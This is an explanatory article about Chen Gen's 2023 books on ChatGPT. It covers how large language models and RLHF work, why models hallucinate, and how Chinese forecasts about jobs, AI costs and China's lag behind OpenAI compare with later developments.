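# Chen Gen's 2023 Books on ChatGPT and Large Language Models

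## The author, the books and their readers

Chen Gen (陈根) is a Chinese writer of popular books on science and technology. In 2023 he published 《ChatGPT：读懂人工智能新纪元》 (roughly, *ChatGPT: Understanding the New Era of Artificial Intelligence*). On 29 September 2023, the Canadian publisher Royal Collins published *The Rise of ChatGPT: An Insight into the Next Era of AI* under the name Kevin Chen. It appears to be the English version of the Chinese book. Both books are about ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and answer questions.

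### ChatGPT reaches China

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but within about ten weeks of its release it was a leading topic there. In a lecture for Sichuan University's library on 8 March 2023, Hu Lin (胡琳, 2023) reported that searches for ChatGPT rose steadily from its release to a peak on 7 February. By then ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users worldwide. *浅析ChatGPT* (2023) ("A brief analysis of ChatGPT"), an article in a Chinese computing journal, describes it as the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time.

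On the day of that peak, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, announced that it would soon release its own chatbot, 文心一言 (Ernie Bot). Alibaba confirmed a day later that it was testing a similar system internally. Google hurried out its chatbot Bard in the same week, and an error in the demonstration cost the company nearly $120 billion in market value, according to Hu. Reports emerged at the end of the month that Tencent had also formed a project team.

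On 26 February the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (文汇报, 2023) reported that China's technology firms had been somewhat caught off guard and that no Chinese counterpart to ChatGPT had a firm release date. Baidu was aiming to release a first version within its search service in March. The speech-technology company iFlytek had started work on a large model in December and planned to put the results into its learning devices in May. NetEase's education arm, Youdao, was trying out the technology for spoken-language tutoring and essay marking. JD and Huawei also confirmed that they were developing something.

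Some Chinese specialists already knew ChatGPT well. Zhang Xiangyu, who led basic research at the institute of the AI company Megvii, told Wenhui Bao that he had tried it every day since its release. He cared less about how much it knew than about its logic, and its grasp of meaning over several turns of conversation was well beyond what he expected. Members of the general public, however, were hearing a great deal about a product that its maker did not offer them, and domestic substitutes were not yet available.

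Lecturers and publishers moved quickly to explain ChatGPT. Hu's talk, which the library streamed live and kept for replay, took place fourteen weeks after ChatGPT's release. The journal that published *浅析ChatGPT* received the manuscript on 2 March 2023 and a revised version on 14 March, the day OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4. The printed article, dated 16 April, included a short comparison of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *浅析ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT might become one of the greatest achievements in computing, but that it still had clear limitations and fell short of "strong" AI, roughly a machine with general intelligence like a person's.

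Many other books on AI came out in the same months as Chen's. Tsinghua University's library lists a 2023 title by Fan Yu, 《人工智能与ChatGPT》 (*Artificial Intelligence and ChatGPT*), among its books on AI. In July, a university press in Xi'an published *ChatGPT簡明教程*, a concise course on ChatGPT by Jiao Licheng (焦李成, 2023). In September, Tsinghua University Press (2023) published a 440-page paperback, which it promoted by citing the popularity of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

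### A writer on new technologies

Chen was already an established author on new technologies when he wrote about ChatGPT. On the bookselling site AbeBooks, he describes himself as a technology writer with interests including frontier technology and medicine, the internet, wearable devices, digital twins, artificial intelligence, 4D printing and the metaverse. He says a few of his works in these fields are bestsellers in China, but gives no titles or sales figures. He urges readers to stay alert to technological change and to "actively embrace the spring that technology brings to humanity."

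In its biography for *The Rise of ChatGPT*, the publisher Royal Collins calls Chen a renowned writer and scholar of science and technology. It lists him as a visiting scholar at Columbia, a postdoctoral scholar at Cambridge and an invited course professor at Peking University. It also credits him with commentary and columns for the *People's Daily*, the state broadcaster CCTV, China Business Network and the web portals Sina and NetEase, and with monographs on finance, science and technology, real estate, medical treatment and industrial design. The biography for an earlier book, *Digital Twin* (2021), is almost the same, except that the postdoctoral post is at Boston University. Neither version gives dates, departments or research topics for the university posts, and neither mentions research on language models or machine learning. These credentials come from the publisher, and they fit a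 commentator on many subjects better than a specialist in the systems that the ChatGPT books explain.

Chen's books in English also cover digital twins and the metaverse. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical object or process, which engineers update with data from the original. Chen wrote about the idea in 2021 and again in *The Digital Twin 2.0* (2024). His book on the metaverse, the merging of physical life with shared virtual worlds, came out less than four months before the ChatGPT book (Chen, 2023). Royal Collins published all four books.

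| English title | Release | Pages | ISBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital Twin* | 30 June 2021 | 324 | 9781487804862 |
| *Metaverse* | 1 June 2023 | 236 | 9781487810238 |
| *The Rise of ChatGPT* | 29 September 2023 | 216 | 9781487811594 |
| *The Digital Twin 2.0* | 31 March 2024 | 244 | 9781487811822 |

Three of these books appeared within ten months. The release dates do not show how long Chen spent on each, and he may have written some of the text years earlier in Chinese. But he must have written the parts about ChatGPT itself during the first rush of interest, because the English book came out only ten months after OpenAI released the chatbot, and that time also had to cover editing, printing and any translation.

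### One book or two

There is strong evidence that the technology writer Kevin Chen is Chen Gen. The author biography for *Digital Twin* begins "Mr. Kevin Chen, or Chen Gen", and the bookseller Tertulia uses the same wording. The biography for the ChatGPT book comes from the same publisher and repeats that text nearly word for word, including the list of media outlets and the residence in Hong Kong, but omits the Chinese name. Kevin Chen is a common name, and the Taiwanese novelist Kevin Chen, who wrote *Ghost Town*, is a different person.

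*The Rise of ChatGPT* is probably a translation of 《ChatGPT：读懂人工智能新纪元》, but this match is less certain. Royal Collins's description mentions neither a Chinese original nor a translator. The match is inferred from the shared author and year and the similar titles, since 新纪元 means "new era" and the English subtitle refers to AI's "next era". Even if the book is a translation, Chen or his editors may have cut, updated or rearranged the text for foreign readers, so a passage in the English book is weak evidence for the exact wording of the Chinese one.

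Royal Collins aimed the English edition at a broad public. It is a hardback priced at US$24.95, and the publisher recommends it to technologists and to anyone "simply interested in the future of our world". The publisher's description covers topics from the rise of chatbots to the threat of job losses, and presents a vision of AI that benefits everyone instead of deepening existing inequalities. It contains nothing about China or competition with OpenAI.

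It is unclear how readers received the books. Chinese readers rate books on the site Douban and comment on the product pages of the online shop JD, as English-speaking readers do on Goodreads and Amazon. Those pages could not be accessed for either of Chen's books, nor could a catalogue record for the Chinese one. Both books' ratings are therefore unconfirmed, as are the Chinese book's publisher, month of publication, length, ISBN and contents. It is also unconfirmed whether a traditional-character edition or further ChatGPT titles by Chen exist. A rating would mean little without the number of people behind it. Douban converts stars into a score out of ten, so if only ten people have rated a book, one reader who switches from five stars to one lowers a simple average by 0.8 points. Comments on shop pages can also mislead, because buyers often write about the delivery or printing before they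 have read the book.

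## How the books explain large language models

It is unconfirmed how Chen explains the workings of ChatGPT in either book. The only evidence is Royal Collins's description of the English one, in which the publisher says that he drew on "the latest research and expert insights". Royal Collins does not mention GPT-3 or human feedback, or indicate whether Chen thinks ChatGPT understands what it writes. Publishers write such descriptions to sell books, so Chen may still have explained the mechanism, but there is no basis for judging whether his account is right.

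The three most important papers came out in 2017, 2020 and March 2022, all before ChatGPT's release, so the research Chen needed was available. A lack of published research would not excuse an error about the basic mechanism in either book. Errors about ChatGPT's own size and training data would be more excusable, because OpenAI had not disclosed them.

### From word prediction to GPT-3

In a September 2023 review, Xia Runze and Li Piji (夏润泽, 李丕绩) trace ChatGPT back to n-gram models, which estimate the next word from counts of short word sequences. Neural networks later replaced the counting, and research on machine translation led to the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 and ChatGPT use.

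The basic task is still to predict what comes next. A large language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Suppose the text so far is "The novel came out in" and the only possible next tokens are 1998, 1999 and 2001, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then picks a token, often at random in these proportions, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In this basic form the model does not look up the year, so an explanation that compares ChatGPT to a search engine or a database is wrong.

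The scores depend on the earlier text, which the transformer uses through a mechanism called attention. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). For each token, the model calculates how relevant the other tokens are, turns those figures into weights that add up to one, and blends information from the tokens in those proportions. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", attention can carry information from "trophy" to "it". Earlier language networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which made it practical to train on very large amounts of text.

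Pronouns like that "it" also come up in the debate over whether ChatGPT understands language. The linguist Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2024) uses sentences with ambiguous pronouns to illustrate its performance in understanding meaning and common-sense reasoning. He attributes its success at prediction to attention combined with the transformer's feed-forward networks, which process each token's information further. Together they track and pass on the grammatical and semantic relations between words. In his comments to Wenhui Bao, Zhang Xiangyu of Megvii also singled out ChatGPT's ability to work out what words refer to.

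Such results count against the idea that a next-token predictor can only string together words that often occur side by side, since choosing the right noun may require information about which object has to fit inside the other. They do not establish that the model understands a suitcase as a person does. A popular book could reasonably argue either position, as long as it did not base its conclusion on the training task alone.

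GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used this design on a far larger scale. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's first GPT model had about 120 million in 2018, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion a year later. The amount of training text and computing power also grew, so the parameter count alone does not explain the improvement. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. OpenAI had not published a parameter count for ChatGPT, which may differ from GPT-3's.

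### What human feedback adds

A model that has learned only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training data. OpenAI's launch announcement calls ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT, a model trained to follow the instructions in a prompt. The InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues (2022), was therefore the best public guide to what separated ChatGPT from GPT-3. Its method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

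1. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model trains on these demonstrations.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step.

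Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This is the most important result to look for in a popular account from 2023, because it shows that size alone does not explain why ChatGPT was better. The raters judged answers to the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent, where a model that follows instructions has a large advantage, so their preference does not show that the smaller model knew more.

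RLHF also does not teach a model to check facts. The reward model predicts what people will prefer, and people can prefer a confident answer that is false. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues found that the training reduced fabrication. On tasks that should be answered using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### Hallucination

Hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or have no source, were already a familiar problem when Chen's books came out. Xia and Li use the term broadly for GPT-3's factual errors, weak logic and hard-to-control output, and describe ChatGPT's additional training as an attempt to reduce these problems. In a review submitted in June 2023 and published in January 2024, Qin Tao (秦涛) attributes ChatGPT's factual errors to its generating text by probability.

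The example of the novel illustrates Qin's point. If the book came out in 1998, a model that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will name a wrong year about one time in three, and the sentence will read just as smoothly. Always choosing the most likely token would fix this case, but if training had made a wrong year the most likely, the model would give that year every time.

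Probability is only part of the explanation, however, because a model can also learn to say that it does not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues argue that some errors are to be expected after pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, especially on facts with no pattern behind them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

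Later training could teach the model to hold back in such cases, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main tests to penalize confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty. A book from 2023 could have warned readers that ChatGPT's fluency is no guide to its accuracy, although this analysis was not yet available. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it cautioned that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible-sounding answers that were wrong.

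## What the books forecast for AI and for China, and what has happened since

Royal Collins's description of Chen's English book mentions two dangers, job losses and deeper inequality. It gives no dates, numbers of jobs or list of industries, and it does not explain Chen's reasoning or the remedies he proposes. It also does not mention misuse, regulation, loss of human control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Chen may discuss any of these in the book itself.

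Both warnings are too vague to check as forecasts. Even one job lost to a chatbot would fulfill the first. The second describes something Chen apparently hopes to prevent, so neither a rise nor a fall in inequality would prove him wrong. No later column or book by him on these subjects has been found, so it is unknown whether he changed his mind between 2024 and 2026.

Other people in China made more definite predictions around the same time. Their predictions are a better guide to what a well-informed observer could have foreseen, and some of the most plausible ones were wrong.

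### Jobs and inequality

Chik's 2023 article *AI may put half of China's jobs at risk* reported on a study suggesting that AI could replace more than half of the jobs in China. The researchers advised workers to take on tasks that need creativity and social intelligence, which would make their positions "invincible". Their estimate covers what AI could do and leaves open how many employers would use it, so a year of low unemployment would not refute it.

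Writers at the Chinese business school CKGSB expected some unemployment, especially in low-skilled or repetitive work, but thought it unlikely that ChatGPT would replace a whole role. They treated a job as a bundle of tasks that companies would separate and recombine. In customer service, a chatbot could work around the clock, but companies would still sometimes need people. Even so, companies could cut jobs without eliminating a whole role. If ten people each spend half their time on routine questions, and a chatbot takes over all of those questions, five people can do the remaining work.

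Feng found that a video game studio in Chengdu needed far fewer people because it had adopted ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Feng also reported on a study that found job openings were disappearing quickly in sales, accounting, training, software development, office management and client services.

The warning about software development has held up better than the advice about creativity. In August 2026 an expert at the research firm Plenum told Fortune (2026) that almost anyone with AI tools could now perform tasks that once took specialised training, particularly in software development and multimedia creation. People who mainly do such tasks may be more likely to be displaced. Fortune also cited Chinese media reports that the number of live-action short series for mobile phones was about 75% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This figure is for productions,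 not jobs, and changes in financing or audience taste may explain part of the fall. Still, such a large drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that creative work is safe.

The evidence on inequality is mixed, and a useful forecast has to name the groups it compares. Fortune cited an International Labour Organization report that women face a higher risk than men of losing work to AI, because they more often do jobs that suit automation, such as assembling electronics, and are underrepresented in science and technology. But electronics assembly has little to do with chatbots, so part of this risk comes from other kinds of automation. Among office workers, AI could even reduce inequality, because specialists may lose some of their pay advantage if people without specialised training can do their work. The owners of a firm that saves on wages could meanwhile gain at the expense of both groups.

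Chinese officials have begun to treat job losses from automation as a matter for legislation. In November 2025 *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School, published a discussion of laws to manage these losses, which acknowledged that they were accelerating. On 27 January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security announced that China would issue official documents on AI's impact on employment. *China on AI Job Loss*, an article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, covers both steps and predicts more laws and regulations, although enforcement may fall short.

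### Errors, reasoning and cost

Chinese specialists disagreed about how much ChatGPT would matter. In *ChatGPT is a 'moon landing' moment for AI*, Jiang reported that a group of experts and investors considered it a turning point but thought inaccurate answers and high costs could hinder adoption. Li Di, chief executive of the chatbot company Xiaoice, thought it unlikely that ChatGPT would immediately bring commercial success and disruption. In an interview that ChinaTalk translated for *ChatGPT: China's AI Researchers React* (2022), he recalled that people had also marvelled at GPT-3 and at AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, and that little seemed to change afterwards.

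Li's evidence included a screenshot then circulating in China. Someone had asked ChatGPT whom Jia Baoyu, the hero of the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, should marry, and it had named his grandmother. Li inferred that OpenAI's trainers had emphasised cause and effect in their example answers. The model had learned the form of an argument, so a careless reader could mistake a badly reasoned answer for a logical one.

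Wang Yonggang, who directed the AI institute of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, similarly warned that existing theory could not guarantee that generated text was logically correct, and that the risk would grow as the imitation improved. He suggested that researchers might involve human experts in training and develop learning algorithms aimed at correctness. Developers did move in that direction, training later reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, partly on problems whose answers a program could check.

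AI's ability to reason and create has advanced furthest in mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which is enough for a gold medal. In 2026, AI systems solved research problems that had been open for decades. Anyone who ruled out AI reasoning or creativity in 2023 was wrong about mathematics, but it is unknown whether Chen thought AI was capable of either.

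Li's complaint still applies, though. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof, but no program can settle a question like whom Jia Baoyu should marry. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that, on questions of fact, most tests still rewarded models for guessing.

The mathematical results do not settle whether AGI has arrived either. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and proving theorems is a small part of that work. A prediction that AGI will arrive by a certain year can therefore be checked only if the author says which definition applies.

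Zhou Ming, founder of the language-technology company Langboat, was more concerned about cost. He told the newspaper 海峡都市报 (2023) in March 2023 that improving AI by adding parameters made it very expensive to train and run, and that researchers needed cheaper methods. Later events supported his view. In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V2 model, priced at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens, enough text for several novels. Alibaba's cloud division responded by cutting the prices of a range of models by up to 97%, and Baidu and Tencent followed, according to a Reuters report carried by the German broadcaster DW (2025).

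The 海峡都市报 article also included a warning about misuse from Li Jianping, a researcher at a cybersecurity think tank. Li said that people could use AI for plagiarism, fraud and misinformation, and that it could help both people who write malicious software and those who defend against it. The warning was sound, but Li didn't say how much misuse to expect or when. None of the specialists in ChinaTalk's translations mentioned that people might lose control of AI.

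Some of the numerical forecasts are hard to check. In late 2022 the brokerage Guotai Junan predicted that AI might generate up to 30% of image content within five years. That period has another year to run, and because the forecast says "up to", even a 2% share would satisfy it. The Zhongguancun Big Data Industry Alliance expected the core of China's "AI digital" businesses to reach 185.3 billion yuan by 2025, growing by about 57.7% a year for five years. That implies nearly tenfold growth, but the result depends on which businesses the alliance includes.

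### Explanations for China's lag

Royal Collins does not mention China in its description, so Chen's view of the country's lag is unknown. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, people began to argue publicly about what caused the lag and how to remedy it.

Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and founder of the startup Lingxin, argued that China must have its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. OpenAI let customers use its key model only through an interface to its own servers. Huang called this an existing bottleneck. A company that depends on such an interface cannot inspect or alter the model, and the supplier can withdraw access at any time.

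He also described a cycle that favours whoever is ahead, in which users produce data, developers use it to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. In his words, "the strong will always be strong." If this cycle were the main source of progress, latecomers would keep falling further behind.

Others blamed money and the organisation of research. The blog post *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?* (2022) argues that most Chinese technology companies sell mainly at home, whereas American companies spread the cost of development over a larger market in Europe and America. The American companies can therefore pay higher salaries and fund long-term research from their profits. The post adds that breakthroughs like ChatGPT rarely come from product departments working to tight schedules.

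In *Beware of the Widening Gap in the AI Field*, Zhao (2023), the founder of the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, warned the industry against complacency and told companies not to dwell on past achievements, because only the next innovation mattered. Li Di thought the gap was easier to close. He said that OpenAI's advantage came from years of concentrating on language models and that others could build up the same experience.

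Many companies were willing to try. Zhang (2023) reported in *China's ChatGPT Fever* that by 21 February 2023, Beijing's municipal government was planning support for domestic models, and a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan had come out of retirement vowing to build a Chinese OpenAI. The authorities may have helped by keeping ChatGPT out. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* cites, without confirming, a Nikkei Asia report that regulators had told Tencent and Alibaba not to provide access to ChatGPT. Tencent did remove related apps from its WeChat service, Jiang found, and Alibaba removed ChatGPT accounts that people were selling on its shopping site Taobao.

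### From Ernie Bot to DeepSeek

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had personally led the work after recognising ChatGPT as a possible threat to China's AI sector, according to Caixin's *China's AI Charge Part 1* (2023). The launch went badly. Baidu showed recordings instead of a live demonstration and did not open the chatbot to the public, although businesses could apply to test it.

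Three days later a stockbroker's report, *"文心一言"发布，国内厂商距离复现ChatGPT有多远？* (2023) ("Ernie Bot is out: how far are Chinese companies from reproducing ChatGPT?"), offered investors some reassurance. Its analysts found Ernie Bot weak at following context, semantic logic and long conversations, but good enough at writing copy to save businesses money. They expected China to overcome its disadvantages in all three ingredients of a large model:

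- **Algorithms.** OpenAI no longer published its models, which made them much harder to reproduce. But academics had already managed fairly successful reproductions, and as people changed jobs and research advanced, the performance of different models would probably converge.
- **Data.** Good labelled data in Chinese was scarce. A model could still learn from English text without harm to its Chinese, and companies with huge numbers of users could improve their data from those users' conversations.
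- **Computing power.** The leading companies had data centres of their own, and computing power was close to a freely traded commodity, so a determined company with enough cash could hope to close the gap.

The analysts were largely right about convergence, but their view of computing power was doubtful even when they wrote it. The United States had restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so money alone was not enough to get them. The analysts also expected the largest companies to benefit most, because of their engineering skill and ability to distribute products, but it was a much smaller company that changed opinion abroad.

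China's progress was hard to judge for the rest of 2023. In June, Lin (2023) quoted the view that Chinese models were "only at the stage of release conferences" and not yet commercially usable. In August, Gordon (2023), in *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up*, still described China as trying to catch up. In October, Baidu claimed that Ernie was as good as ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). In January 2024, Zhu and Liu (2024), in *大型语言模型行业图谱*, a Tsinghua University survey of the industry, wrote that China had followed quickly and reached a leading position with its own technology. They attributed OpenAI's success to a change of strategy, technical breakthroughs, enormous funding and abundant computing power, much the same factors that the pessimists had listed a year earlier.

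In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DW (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek's model was the best performer or at least on a par with the best American ones. His assessment is stronger evidence than Baidu's claim because it came from outside the company and outside China. At least two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, also had models that reportedly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model.

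Ernie Bot appeared in 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, and was a weaker imitation of it. R1 appeared in 2025, about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, and was similar to it in ability. Because the delays were almost the same, release dates alone would not show the improvement.

R1 also tested the earlier explanations for China's lag. DeepSeek had no mass audience before its release, so it did not need Huang's cycle of users and data to catch up. The blog post was right that breakthroughs tend to come from research departments. Reuters described DeepSeek as resembling a research laboratory, staffed mainly by young graduates and doctoral students from China's top universities. But a small home market did not hold DeepSeek back, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could pay for the research from his hedge fund. In a July 2024 interview, Liang said that he did not care about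 the price war and was aiming for AGI. He argued that large foundation models needed continual innovation, and that the technology giants, with their high costs and top-down management, had limited capacity for it.

China was still short of chips, but DeepSeek had found ways to do more with less computing power. Wu (2025), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described this in *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考* as using software to make up for hardware. Wu gave equal weight to DeepSeek's decision to release its models with open weights, which meant that anyone could download the trained parameters and run the models on their own machines. This openness helped DeepSeek spread its technology and build an ecosystem around it. Huang Tiejun, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had foreseen this kind of contest in March 2023, when he told 海峡都市报 that ChatGPT might develop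 into something like an operating system and that competition between ecosystems would be the focus of the information industry for the next ten years.

### Chinese models in American companies

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese. They trail the leading American models, most of which are closed, by some months. The size of the gap depends on the tests used, and comparisons of released models leave out the stronger systems that the leading laboratories have not released. Li Di's view that others could replicate OpenAI's experience has held up well, and so has the stockbroker's prediction of convergence. China has not overtaken the United States, although Zhu and Liu's talk of a leading position might suggest that it would.

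In early 2023, few people were discussing whether American companies would come to rely on Chinese models. In October 2025, Brian Chesky, chief executive of the American home-rental company Airbnb, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for its customer-service chatbot and called them very good, fast and cheap. The chatbot also used American models, including some from OpenAI.

Huang Minlie wanted China to avoid depending on a company like OpenAI, which could refuse to serve Chinese customers. American companies that rely on Chinese open-weight models face less risk of a sudden cut-off, because the developer cannot take back a model they have already downloaded.
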